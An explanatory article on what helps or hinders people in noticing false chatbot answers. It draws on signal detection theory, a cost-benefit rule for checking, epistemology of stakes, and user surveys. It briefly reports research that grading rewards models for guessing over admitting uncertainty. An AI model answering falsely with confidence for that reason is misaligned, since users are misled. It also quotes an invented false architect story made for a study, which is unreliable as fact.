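# How Context and Purpose Affect Whether People Notice Chatbot Hallucinations

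## What does it take to notice that a chatbot's answer is false?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary prose. They run on large language models, which are computer programs that have learned from huge amounts of text which words tend to follow which. People use chatbots to draft letters at work, revise for exams and settle small questions at home, and some of the answers they get are false. Researchers call these false answers hallucinations. Whether a user notices one may depend on both the user and the circumstances, such as what the answer is for, how serious a mistake would be and how hard the question is. Psychologists, human–computer interaction researchers and specialists in how people supervise machines have all studied parts of this problem.

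### False answers that read like true ones

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model that is false or that its source does not support. For example, if a chatbot summarizes a lease and mentions a ban on pets that the lease does not contain, the ban is a hallucination, even if such bans are common in other leases.

Julia Morgan designed Hearst Castle. For an experiment in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin had a chatbot write a false answer about who the architect was. It names Giancarlo Fabbroni, a struggling Italian immigrant who drew the plans at night and died penniless before the builders finished. The answer includes a date and reads like an encyclopedia entry. Across the experiment, false answers in this neutral tone were about as long as true ones, averaging 65 words compared with 66.

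Pak and colleagues asked for a falsehood, but chatbots also produce falsehoods without being asked to. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different wrong titles. Their explanation starts with how developers grade models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that admits uncertainty, just as a student scores better by guessing on a multiple-choice exam than by leaving questions blank. The same group wrote in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that the problem persists even in state-of-the-art models. *New sources of inaccuracy* distinguishes hallucinations from most human misinformation because they can occur without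 anyone intending to deceive.

Readers tend to think text is more likely to be true when it is easy to read. This can work well where ease of reading and accuracy go together, but a language model easily produces fluent prose whether or not the content is right. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) describes a study with 81 participants. Without added signals about where the text came from, fluent hallucinations got an average score of 6.28 and true passages 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .43). This result does not prove that readers see no difference, but it gives no sign that they favoured the true text.

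Hedging may be only a weak sign that a chatbot's answer is false. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five models whose weights anyone can download, once in full and once with a key detail missing. The models used hedges such as "I think" or "might" in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Given one wrong answer and one right one, a reader who always picked the more hedged answer as the wrong one would be correct about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The study's error rates are a poor guide to the strongest chatbots, since half the questions were deliberately incomplete and the models ran with reasoning switched off or turned down. The finding about hedging is more useful, and it held on the complete questions too, where only 22.3% of wrong answers carried a hedge.

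Sometimes the text does contain a clue. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) examines real conversations from 2023. In one, a user asked whether an object that falls 100 metres hits the ground with the same energy it would gain from being lifted 100 metres. The chatbot said no, then gave the same formula for both cases. A reader who compares the two sentences can catch that error without looking anything up. The Fabbroni paragraph contains no such clue, so a reader who has never heard of Julia Morgan has to check another source.

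### From doubt to reliance

"Noticing" a hallucination can mean several different things. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of people using AI to get something done, with an eye to the chatbots that companies, hospitals and universities offer the public. They separate three things:

- Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking.
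- Verification is checking the answer against something else, such as another source, a test or one's own working. A user can attempt it without success.
- Reliance is letting the answer shape what one decides or produces.

In the simplest case, these steps happen in order. The traveller finds the story of the secret architect a little too good to be true, looks up the castle's history, reads that Julia Morgan designed it, and leaves Fabbroni out of the holiday blog. The traveller has achieved detection, which means correctly identifying a false answer as false. Including Fabbroni in the blog would have been overreliance, which means relying on a wrong answer.

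Blanchard and colleagues describe two ways a user may become skeptical of an answer. The user may notice something wrong with it, such as an inconsistency or a conflict with what they already know. Or the user may know that answers of a certain type, such as citations or medical advice, are more often wrong or more harmful when wrong, and may grow wary before finding any fault in this one. None of the studies in the review varied the type of content to test whether this second route occurs.

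Each step in noticing a false answer can fail on its own. For example, people who doubt an answer often don't check it. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students knew that AI can be "deceptively confident", but most still relied on their impression of an answer instead of checking it systematically. Checking takes time and may not be worth the effort.

A check can also miss the error. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 every time, although the correct answer is 1. A user who repeated the question to check the answer, and got the same number, would become more confident in a false answer. Checking only that a cited article exists has the same weakness, because a real article may not support the claim.

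Other users throw out an answer without learning what was wrong with it. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland. A few of those who had encountered hallucinations said they noticed them through intuition or common sense. Another participant, who uses the chatbot to shorten texts, discards any result they don't like. This protects users from some false answers, but they also lose true answers that sound odd, and they don't learn which sentence was false.

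People rely on chatbot answers without checking them. Blanchard and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its website chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same site. They also cite a public database of legal cases involving AI hallucinations, which had 1,434 entries by May 2026. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing invented citations, treating these as professional failures to verify rather than excusable faults of the tool.

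Checking a chatbot's answers may not require distrust. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, asked 153 frequent chatbot users how far they generally trust a chatbot's answers and whether they double-check before acting on them. The two had no detectable relation (r = .01, with a 95% confidence interval from −.15 to .17). Some people may check out of routine. The evidence is limited because it rests on one survey question each for trust and checking, on self-reports, and on a sample made up mostly of students in technical subjects. It can rule out a moderate or strong tendency for trusting users to check less, but not a slight one. General trust in chatbots also differs from doubt about a particular answer. Still, a researcher who sees someone check an answer cannot infer that the person suspected it was false.

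These distinctions matter more because few studies measure every step. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate, nearly all measure reliance, but only six measure verification and two measure skepticism. When fewer people in these studies use a false answer, it is usually unclear whether they noticed the error or just became less willing to accept answers in general.

### Five things that make up "context"

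The word "context" also covers several different things. For example, a paralegal, a student and a tenant might each ask the same chatbot to summarize the same tenancy law, and each might get a summary that gives the wrong notice period for ending a lease.

| | Paralegal | Student | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting (where the chatbot is used) | Work | Study | Private life |
| User goal (what the answer is for) | Produce a memo for a lawyer | Learn the rules for an exam | Decide when to move out |
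| Stakes (what a false answer costs, and whom) | The client's case, perhaps the paralegal's job | A few marks | A month's rent, or the home |
| Task difficulty (what the task demands of this person) | Routine | Moderate | Hard |
| Subject matter | Housing law | Housing law | Housing law |

If the paralegal catches the wrong notice period and the tenant does not, the setting may have nothing to do with it. The paralegal has read such laws before, finds the task easy, and has to write something that a lawyer will read, while the tenant only wants a date. The stakes are not always higher at work either, since the tenant may well have the most to lose here. The example gives all three people the same subject, but over an ordinary week the paralegal's questions would mostly concern law and the tenant's might concern recipes and train times. Comparing "work" with "private" answers would then partly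 mean comparing law with recipes.

Each component can in principle change while the others stay the same. The tenant might read the law out of curiosity or after receiving an eviction letter, which changes the stakes and, unless one is careful, the goal as well. The paralegal might have to judge whether a colleague's summary is correct instead of writing a new one. The law might be one page long or include forty pages of exceptions.

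Users do not separate stakes, difficulty and subject knowledge when they describe their own habits. One participant quoted by Ryser and colleagues would never trust ChatGPT for "important and complex questions, especially in areas where I have no knowledge myself". The participant mentions all three, so we cannot tell which one makes this person careful.

### Telling a sharp eye from a suspicious one

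The number of errors people catch is also an ambiguous measure, because someone who calls every answer false will catch every hallucination. Signal detection theory offers a way around this. Psychologists first used it to study how well listeners pick out a faint tone from noise, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to spot faulty AI outputs.

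The theory assumes that every answer gives the reader some impression of wrongness. False answers give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The reader calls an answer false once the impression passes a certain threshold. Two proportions then describe the reader's performance. The hit rate, H, is the share of false answers that the reader calls false, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of true answers that the reader calls false. From these one can calculate two measures, with the formulas that Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out:

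d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′ (read "d prime"), is the distance between the average impressions that false and true answers make. When d′ is 0, the reader cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, shows which way the reader leans. It is negative when the reader is inclined to call answers false and positive when the reader is inclined to let them pass.

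Take an invented case in which two readers each go through 100 answers, 20 of them false and 80 true.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| False answers flagged | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| True answers flagged | 8 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
| H | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| d′ | 0.84 + 1.28 ≈ 2.1 | 0.84 − 0 ≈ 0.8 |
| c | −½(0.84 − 1.28) ≈ 0.2 | −½(0.84 + 0) ≈ −0.4 |

B is worse than A at telling true answers from false ones, but they would get the same score in a study that planted 20 errors and counted only catches. B catches as many errors as A by calling more answers false, including half of the true ones. If B were as reluctant as A to call an answer false, with d′ unchanged, B would catch only about 12 of the 20 errors. Two out of three answers that A flags are false, compared with two out of seven for B, so B would spend most of any checking time on true answers.

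Circumstances can change one measure without changing the other. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example of juries, the judge's definition of reasonable doubt changes how willing jurors are to convict but not how well they tell the guilty from the innocent. Jurors also want less evidence when the penalty is light. Factory inspectors find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their criterion has changed, not their ability to see faults. Similarly, a chatbot user with a lot at stake could reject more answers, and so catch more hallucinations, without being any better at telling false answers from true ones.

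Researchers can calculate F only if they also score how people respond to true answers. To separate d′ cleanly from c, the impressions must follow a normal curve with the same spread for true and false answers. Researchers can check this with confidence ratings, but not with plain true-or-false judgements. If a test has only three planted errors, a person may catch all three, which gives a hit rate of 1 and an infinite z. One common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms, and 1 to the number of answers of each kind, before calculating the rates.

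Researchers also don't all label the outcomes the same way. In the Hearst Castle experiment, Pak and colleagues gave students a 30-question quiz in which nine of the chatbot's answers were hallucinations. Students who got politely worded answers were slightly more sensitive and more cautious than those who got neutral ones. The researchers counted accepting a correct answer as a hit and accepting a hallucination as a false alarm, the reverse of the coding above. A "conservative" student in their results is therefore a suspicious one, and would have a lower c here.

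## When is an answer worth checking?

Even people who are good at spotting false answers have to decide which answers to check. Checking every answer would use up much of the time a chatbot saves, and many errors would do no harm if missed. A simple way to decide is to compare the effort a check takes with the harm it prevents on average.

### A rule for when a check pays

Suppose someone is about to use a chatbot's answer. Let p be the chance that the answer contains a consequential error, meaning one that will cause a loss if the person relies on it. L is the size of that loss, d is the chance that a check finds the error in time, and c is the cost of checking. (This c is an amount of money or time. It has nothing to do with the criterion c of signal detection theory, which happens to share the letter.)

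A person who doesn't check loses p·L on average. A person who checks pays c every time and still suffers the loss when the answer is wrong and the check misses the error, so the average cost is c + p·(1 − d)·L. Checking is cheaper when c + p·(1 − d)·L is less than p·L, which simplifies to:

p · d · L > c

In the invented cases below, c is €0.60, which is two minutes for someone who values their time at €18 an hour.

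| Answer | p | d | L | p · d · L | Worth €0.60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia question at dinner | 0.05 | 0.8 | €1 | €0.04 | No |
| Citation in an essay | 0.05 | 0.9 | €60 | €2.70 | Yes |
| Same citation, better chatbot | 0.005 | 0.9 | €60 | €0.27 | No |
| Figure in a company report: loss to the firm | 0.05 | 0.9 | €1,000 | €45 | Yes |
| Same figure: loss to the employee | 0.05 | 0.9 | €10 | €0.45 | No |

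The trivia answer is worth a glance but not a two-minute check. At €18 an hour, €0.04 is the value of eight seconds, so checking would be worthwhile only if the evidence were more or less on the screen already.

The citation is worth checking if p is above 1.1%, or about one bad citation in ninety. If a better chatbot lowers p to 0.5%, the student is better off not checking, and will then occasionally hand in an invented source. So a user who misses an error was not necessarily careless.

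An employee may skip a check that the firm would want made. The firm stands to lose €1,000, so the check is worth €45 to the firm. The employee bears only €10 of that loss, perhaps as an awkward talk with a manager, so the check is worth €0.45 to the employee. If the employee values the two minutes of effort at €0.60, they will skip the check, even though it is worth 75 times that much to the firm. The firm could fix this by making the employee bear a little over €13 of the loss or by shortening the check to less than 90 seconds. Courts that sanction lawyers for invented citations in effect increase the lawyer's share of the loss.

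The rule leaves out the harm a check can do. Suppose the student has a 2% chance of wrongly deciding that a sound citation is fake, and replacing it costs €20 worth of work. With p at 0.005, that mistake costs about €0.40 per citation on average, while catching real errors saves €0.27, so checking would be a bad idea even if it took no time. The rule also treats a certain loss of €1 and a 1% chance of losing €100 as equally bad, but many people would pay extra to avoid the risk of losing €100.

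### What each part of the context should change

Stakes are the component of context that fits the rule most directly. If the loss L doubles, so does the value of checking, provided the person who would check bears the loss.

In this rule, the setting matters only through the four quantities. At work, an employee may have a boss who notices mistakes (a higher L), a subscription to a legal database (a lower c and a higher d) or a different mix of questions (a different p). If people check more at work even when all four quantities are the same as at home, the rule cannot explain the difference, though habit or an office policy might.

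The user's goal affects which errors matter. If a chatbot names the wrong director for a film, the mistake matters to someone writing a review but not to someone who wants to know whether the film is suitable for children. Looking up a claim adds little work for someone whose goal is to judge whether it is true, because checking is already part of the task. A student who reads the original source may also learn something from it, which offsets some of the time spent checking.

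A harder task can make an answer either more or less worth checking. Suppose a harder question doubles p to 0.10, but a check takes twenty minutes and finds only 60% of errors. With L still at €60, the check is worth €3.60 and costs €6. The harder answer is twice as likely to be wrong, yet it's less worth checking than the easy one. If the check took five minutes, it would cost €1.50 and be well worth doing. So a finding that people check hard answers less often would not show that they had misjudged the risk.

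Subject matter can change p. It can also change d and c, because some subjects have an authoritative source that anyone can open and others don't. A user who knows the subject may catch an error just by reading the answer, with almost no effort.

### Nobody knows p

Users don't know how likely an answer is to be wrong, though all of this assumes they do. Sometimes a rough idea is enough. The trivia answer would need a 75% chance of being wrong to justify a two-minute check, while the firm's figure is worth checking even if only one such figure in 1,500 is wrong. But the citation is worth checking if it has a 5% chance of being wrong and not if it has a 0.5% chance, and few students could say which is closer to the truth.

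People learn a chatbot's error rate slowly from experience. A student who checks twenty citations and finds nothing wrong might think the chatbot is reliable. But this would happen about 36% of the time if p were 0.05 and about 90% of the time if p were 0.005, so it only weakly favours the lower figure. A student who never checks learns even less, since an undetected error looks just like a correct answer. Early checks therefore have some extra value, because they help the student decide what to do with later answers. The difficulty of estimating p is also a reason to doubt that people apply anything like the rule in their heads, and psychologists have proposed less demanding ways in which people might decide what to question.

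### Watching, trusting and foraging

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. It compares these mechanisms to how pedestrians move through a crowd. They trust each other not to collide, but they also track where others are going, usually without being aware of it, and pay more attention when someone looks distracted or aggressive.

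Low-effort monitoring of this kind could make up for some of what users don't know about p. Checking every citation from the better chatbot isn't worthwhile, but suppose that at a glance the student finds 80% of bad citations suspicious and 10% of good ones. About 3.9% of the suspicious citations are bad, so checking one of them is worth €2.09, while checking one of the others is worth about €0.06. The student should look up only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the total. If bad citations look exactly like good ones, however, being suspicious of a citation doesn't make it any more worth checking.

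Sperber and colleagues expect people to put very little effort into vigilance when information is irrelevant to them. They were responding to experiments by Daniel Gilbert and others, which seemed to show that people automatically believe what they read. Participants saw statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal saying whether it was true or false. If they were distracted during the signal "false", they tended to remember the statement as true. But nobody can conclude anything useful from learning that a Monishna is not a star. When other researchers ran a similar experiment with statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", automatic acceptance disappeared.

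Relevance resembles L, but the two can differ. Celebrity gossip may hold a reader's attention although nothing depends on it, while a dull figure on a tax form may cost a lot of money if it is wrong. Sperber and colleagues accept that trust in a source should ideally vary with the topic, the audience and the circumstances, but adjusting it so finely takes mental effort, so people often settle for a general impression of how reliable the source is. A chatbot user might therefore apply the same p to geography, case law and medical doses.

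The account is also difficult to apply to chatbots. Sperber and colleagues think the main danger in human communication is that speakers have their own interests and may deceive. A hallucination is closer to a failure of competence, so people who look for motives to deceive may see nothing suspicious.

According to communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, summarized in *When to believe lies*, people believe what others tell them, usually without considering whether it is true, unless something triggers suspicion. They can't check everything they're told, and most people are honest most of the time. Triggers include an obvious motive for lying, a shifty manner, a contradiction, a conflict with known facts and a warning from someone else. Motive and manner are of little use with a chatbot, and a well-written hallucination may contain no contradiction or conflict that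 the user can see.

Levine also points to hundreds of experiments in which people had to sort honest messages from lies. They were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and they leaned towards belief even after a warning that some messages were deceptive. The liars were human, so these results don't measure how well users spot hallucinations. The experiments also prompted participants to think about honesty by asking them to judge it. Clare and Levine (2019), in *Documenting the Truth-Default*, found that people seldom assess truthfulness without such a prompt. In *Automated Trust* (2026), Levine extends the theory to AI, starting from students who used hallucinated references. The tendency to believe may be weaker outside conversation, though. *Extending Truth-Default Theory to Misinformation* notes that some findings from misinformation research challenge the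 theory.

If Levine is right, the student with a €60 citation departs from the rule mainly by not estimating p or L at all, rather than by estimating them badly. Stakes would then change behaviour only if they triggered scrutiny, and Clare (2014), in *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment*, proposed that a personal interest in the outcome might do so. Sperber and colleagues object that a person who is not already vigilant could not recognise when the circumstances call for vigilance. This seems right, but a very low level of monitoring would satisfy the objection, and the two theories would then be hard to tell apart. They differ more clearly on what happens as an answer gradually becomes more important. Scrutiny should rise gradually too if vigilance adjusts to relevance, but stay near zero and then jump if vigilance needs a trigger.

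Information foraging theory, which Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card developed in the 1990s, describes how people look for information once they have a reason to. It treats them like animals looking for food, which move on when they could eat faster somewhere else. Comparing checks by their gain per minute can give a different answer from a rule that considers each check separately. Suppose a student has two minutes before a deadline. Checking one citation would take the full two minutes and is worth €2.70. Checking any of four quotations would take thirty seconds and is worth €1.20. Every check passes the rule, but the student should check the four quotations, which are worth €4.80 together.

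Foragers also follow cues about where they are likely to find something, and chatbots often provide poor ones. A phrase like "studies show" makes an answer look supported but doesn't make it easier to check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) draws on foraging theory to study recorded chatbot conversations. Among 368,644 exchanges in which the user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% of the chatbot's answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The gap is large, although the records may lack some sources that users could see on screen.

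This fits a pattern in the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. People tended to rely less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources, which make checking easier. Explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. But users who follow links will check the answers that have them, and the worst errors may be in answers without links.

### Do higher stakes take away knowledge?

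High stakes affect when to check, and philosophers have argued over whether they also affect what a person knows. The usual example is the bank case, which Keith DeRose introduced in 1992 and Jason Stanley later adapted. Bob wants to avoid a long queue on Friday by depositing money on Saturday instead. His wife says many banks close on Saturdays. Bob replies that he knows this one will be open because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago, and the bank will in fact be open. In one version, little depends on the deposit. In the other, a very important cheque will bounce if the money isn't in the account by Monday. Many philosophers have felt that Bob knows the bank will be open in the low-stakes version but not in the high-stakes one, although his evidence is the same.

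DeRose's explanation is contextualism, the view that how much evidence a person needs for "she knows" to be true depends on the speaker's context (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Contextualism in Epistemology*). *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology* (Kim, 2017) retells his example of three colleagues who see John's hat on his office door and hear someone mention him. One, collecting on a small bet, says that her colleague Lena knows John was in. Another, talking to the police, says that Lena doesn't know. Both seem to be right. Stanley instead holds that "know" keeps the same meaning, and that whether a belief is knowledge depends partly on the stakes for the person who has it, a view called pragmatic encroachment.

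Ordinary people mostly don't share the intuition. *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (Rose, Machery and colleagues, 2017) tested Bob's story on 4,504 people at 19 sites in 16 countries. Among the 3,530 who correctly said how important the deposit was, 85% agreed that Bob knew in the low-stakes version and 82% in the high-stakes one. When a stricter question let them answer that Bob only thinks he knows, 63% and 58% still said he knew. The differences were statistically significant but small. These results are a serious problem for anyone who defends encroachment by appealing to how people use the word "know".

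Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath have an argument that does not depend on how people use the word. Fantl and McGrath (2019), in *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment*, put it roughly like this:

1. If you know something, your evidence for it is good enough for you to rely on it.
2. Whether evidence is good enough to rely on can depend on the stakes, even when it is the kind of evidence that can give knowledge.
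3. So whether you know something can depend on the stakes.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot about the notice period for ending a lease. The answer is correct, and answers like it are right 99% of the time. If the tenant is just curious, that may be enough to count as knowledge. Then an eviction letter arrives, and acting on the answer without checking would be reckless. By the first premise, the tenant no longer knows the notice period, though neither the answer nor the evidence has changed. The second premise assumes fallibilism, the view that one can know something without being certain of it. Someone who thinks knowledge requires certainty can reject that premise, but would have to say that the tenant never knew the notice period. Fantl and McGrath accept the conclusion reluctantly, and say they would drop it if they knew of a good defence of the certainty requirement.

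Charity Anderson and John Hawthorne object that Fantl and McGrath's view has odd consequences. Suppose a train passenger doesn't know whether the train stops in Foxboro, then learns that asking the attendant will cost $500. It is now sensible to board without asking. Fantl and McGrath deny that the passenger now knows where the train stops, because the fee doesn't give the passenger enough warrant to treat the stop as a reason for acting. They accept that a passenger may lose knowledge on hearing about an urgent interview and regain it if the interview is cancelled. They also accept that being able to check for free might remove knowledge in a low-stakes case. If so, a link beside every chatbot answer could reduce what users know until they click it.

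The inconvenience of checking can matter even when very little is at stake. In *Defending Interest Relative Invariantism*, Brian Weatherson describes a man who walks to a shop from memory instead of looking at the map on his phone. He has at most a 95% chance of being right. Looking would interrupt his stroll for a few seconds, and being wrong would be at least twenty times as bad, so he should look. Weatherson concludes that the man doesn't know where the shop is. Under the checking rule, the man should also look at the map, but the rule doesn't imply anything about what he knows.

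Purists hold that only things that bear on whether a belief is true, such as evidence, can affect whether it is knowledge. Many of them reject Fantl and McGrath's first premise. Kim describes Jessica Brown's example of a surgeon who has studied a patient's chart and knows that the left kidney has to come out, but sensibly looks again just before operating. Brown (2008) argues along these lines in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning* against the idea that knowing something is always enough to act on it. In *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, McGrath examines a milder reply, which is that the tenant's knowledge gives a reason for acting, but the high stakes defeat that reason without removing the knowledge.

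Purism has awkward consequences too. In *Interests*, Weatherson (2024) imagines offering someone a bet on the date of the Battle of Agincourt. If she is right, a baby gets a second of joy, and if she is wrong, all of humanity suffers forever. Any sensible person would decline the bet. But if she still knows the date, as purists usually hold, she can be led to say that the battle was in 1415 but might not have been, which sounds incoherent.

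Roeber's *How to Argue for Pragmatic Encroachment* makes a related argument with smaller prizes. A bird expert gets a jellybean for correctly answering whether hawks are raptors, and an agonising electric shock for answering wrongly. If she knows that they are, she can work out that answering "yes" will have the best result. Roeber thinks that knowing this would entitle her to answer. Since she should keep quiet, Roeber concludes that she doesn't know that hawks are raptors. Purists reply that a rational person goes by the expected result, which includes the small chance of a shock, and not by the result that will actually occur. This reply seems stronger for chatbot answers, because the checking rule already takes the chance of error into account and doesn't depend on whether the user knows.

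Both camps think that the tenant with the eviction letter should check. They differ over the verification standard, which is how much support a user demands before using an answer. If Fantl and McGrath are right, the support needed to know something rises with the support needed to act on it, so a tenant who says "I know it's two months, I'm just making sure" is wrong about what they know. For purists, the tenant's statement makes sense because the standard for knowing stays fixed while the standard for acting moves. The purist view fits more easily with Pyae's finding that general trust and double-checking were unrelated, though that survey covered neither knowledge nor stakes. The purist view also suggests that researchers who want to know whether stakes matter should observe whether people check, as well as asking how sure they are.

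Contextualism, the view that the standard for "knowing" depends on the speaker's situation, raises a different problem for surveys. On this view, an employee who says "I always make sure I know it's right" may mean that they opened the original report. The same person, talking about a recipe at home, may mean only that the answer sounded familiar.

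## Do people say they check more for work and study than in private life?

Many chatbot users say they check answers for a university essay or a work document but not answers to trivia questions. But in larger surveys, most employees and students admit to having used AI output without evaluating it, and it isn't clear that people at work report more checking than chatbot users in general. The researchers asked different people different questions, so it is hard to tell from their figures whether the setting makes a difference.

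### People who check essays but not trivia

Some of the most detailed descriptions come from an online survey that Ryser and colleagues ran from 6 December 2024 to 8 January 2025. They recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email. Of the 192 people who took part, 65% lived in Germany and 29% in Switzerland, and about a quarter were students. Five never used chatbots, so the results cover the other 187. The questions used ChatGPT as the example, and most let people answer in their own words.

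Of the participants, 38% said they always verify chatbot answers, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. A quarter said they decide whether to verify based on the likely consequences of an error. The true share could be larger, since some people may do this without thinking to mention it.

One participant checks an answer again "if it really has to be correct", for example in a university essay. Others don't check simple facts, general knowledge or things that don't matter to them personally. This is roughly what the checking rule recommends, but it doesn't show that the setting itself matters. The essay writer checks because the answer has to be right, which can also be true at home, for example with a dose of medicine.

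The participant who would never trust ChatGPT on "important and complex questions" says they are more likely to check an answer when a mistake would have a greater impact, when they know too little to judge it themselves, or when it seems illogical. None of these reasons depends on whether the question is for work, study or private life. The same person relies heavily on ChatGPT for "everyday questions or purchasing decisions", although a bad purchase costs money. Some people may treat private questions as minor out of habit, even when they aren't.

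Stakes also affected how participants talked about trust. The essay writer trusts an answer "100%" when an error wouldn't matter, but only 70–80% when the answer has to be correct. An answer doesn't become less likely to be true when more depends on it, so the writer probably means willingness to use the answer without checking. If so, a survey question about trust measures both how reliable people think the chatbot is and how important their questions are.

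About two-thirds of participants (68%) said they had come across hallucinations. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% said it was unchanged, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot. Unchanged trust isn't necessarily a bad sign, since some participants were skeptical from the start. The 31% is partly due to the survey itself, which showed participants an example of a hallucination. "Damn, now I have even less trust," wrote one participant, who had used ChatGPT to summarize a lot of texts.

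Some other participants said they always verify ChatGPT's output but also said they accept its summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues suggest that time pressure or the complexity of the task might explain such contradictions. Another possibility is that these participants don't think of a summary as a set of claims that could be false. Checking a summary properly also means reading the original text, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. Some of the 38% who said they "always verify" therefore don't, but they may have answered honestly while thinking of the kind of question they usually look up.

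### What employees and students admit to

Surveys of employees seem to show much less care. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. Among employees who use AI, 66% said they had relied on its output at work without evaluating the information. Ryser and colleagues cite this result as showing that 66% of employees trust chatbot output without checking it.

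When asked how often they had ever failed to check, 34% of employees answered "never", 24% "rarely" and 42% something between "sometimes" and "very often". The 66% therefore includes everyone who remembers failing to check even once. It is close to the 62% of participants in the German and Swiss survey who said they don't always verify. The two surveys look contradictory mainly because one headline figure is the share of people who always check and the other is the share who have ever failed to.

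Gillespie and colleagues also asked employees how often they practice five habits of critical engagement with AI, such as verifying its accuracy before using it or considering its limitations. About half said they engage critically on a regular basis, and no more than 56% answered "most of the time" or "always" for any one habit. An employee who checks nine answers out of ten could count both as regularly engaging critically and as having relied on AI without evaluating it.

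Students admitted to more lapses than employees. Among students who use AI, 76% said they had relied on its output in their studies without evaluating it, ten percentage points more than employees. Yet 52% of these students said they regularly engage critically with it, about the same as employees. The difference in lapses may be because students use AI more often, which gives them more chances to have skipped a check at least once. About half use it for their studies at least weekly, while fewer than a third of employees use it that often for work. If everyone were equally careful and skipped one check in a hundred, 39% of people would have skipped at least one after 50 answers, and 87% after 200.

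Most students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* went by their impression of an answer. A student who does this might truthfully tell Gillespie and colleagues that they "critically evaluate" AI output, because judging whether an answer sounds right is a kind of evaluation, even though it would not have helped with the Fabbroni story.

If people are more careful when their job is more important, carefulness should differ between kinds of work. Gillespie and colleagues compared employees in 18 sectors, including health care, finance and retail. After accounting for how often people use AI, they found no differences between sectors in complacent or inappropriate use. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people in high-stakes fields check more, because the measure also covers breaking company rules and hiding the use of AI. Jobs within a sector also differ in their stakes,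 since a hospital employs people who write newsletters as well as people who treat patients.

Employees' knowledge and skill in using AI predicted critical engagement better. In a statistical model that included several possible influences, they had the strongest link with it, with a coefficient of 0.41. Trust in AI at work came next, at −0.24, so employees who trusted AI more were less critical than others who were similar on the other factors.

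This can be reconciled with Pyae's finding that trust and double-checking were unrelated, because knowledge of AI could hide the effect of trust. People who know more about AI also tend to trust it more, and Gillespie and colleagues report correlations between 0.23 and 0.45. If the coefficients are standardized and only trust and knowledge matter, the highest of those correlations would make the overall correlation between trust and critical engagement about −0.24 + 0.41 × 0.45, or −0.06. A survey of 153 people would be unlikely to detect a correlation that small.

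Employees with AI training were more likely than others to engage critically most of the time or always (53% compared with 40%), but also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% compared with 46%). The difference in complacent use remained after the researchers accounted for how often people use AI. Training may make people overconfident with some answers and careful with others. It may also teach them to recognise their own careless use, in which case untrained employees could be just as careless without knowing it.

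Seniority may also matter. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports on an August 2026 survey of 5,002 American office workers who use AI at work, conducted by Charter, a workplace research and media company. About a third of executives (32.8%) and managers (34.8%) said they trust AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of employees who don't manage anyone. Yet executives' decisions usually affect more people, so if higher stakes made people warier, we would expect executives to trust AI less than those employees do.

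Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, thinks AI suits executives' questions better. Executives often want a summary, while other employees need a specific answer to their problem, which AI may not be as good at giving. If he is right, executives may have less reason to doubt the answers they get. They may also be less able to see when a summary is wrong. We can't tell which from the survey, or whether executives check less, because it measured trust and not checking. It does show that people at work have very different attitudes to AI.

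### Chatbot users in general

In April 2026 the security company F-Secure surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and Britain, and a little over 1,000 of them answered the questions for chatbot users. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 29.9% of users check answers regularly, 34.6% only sometimes and 35.5% rarely or never. But nearly 90% said that checking is fully or mostly their own responsibility.

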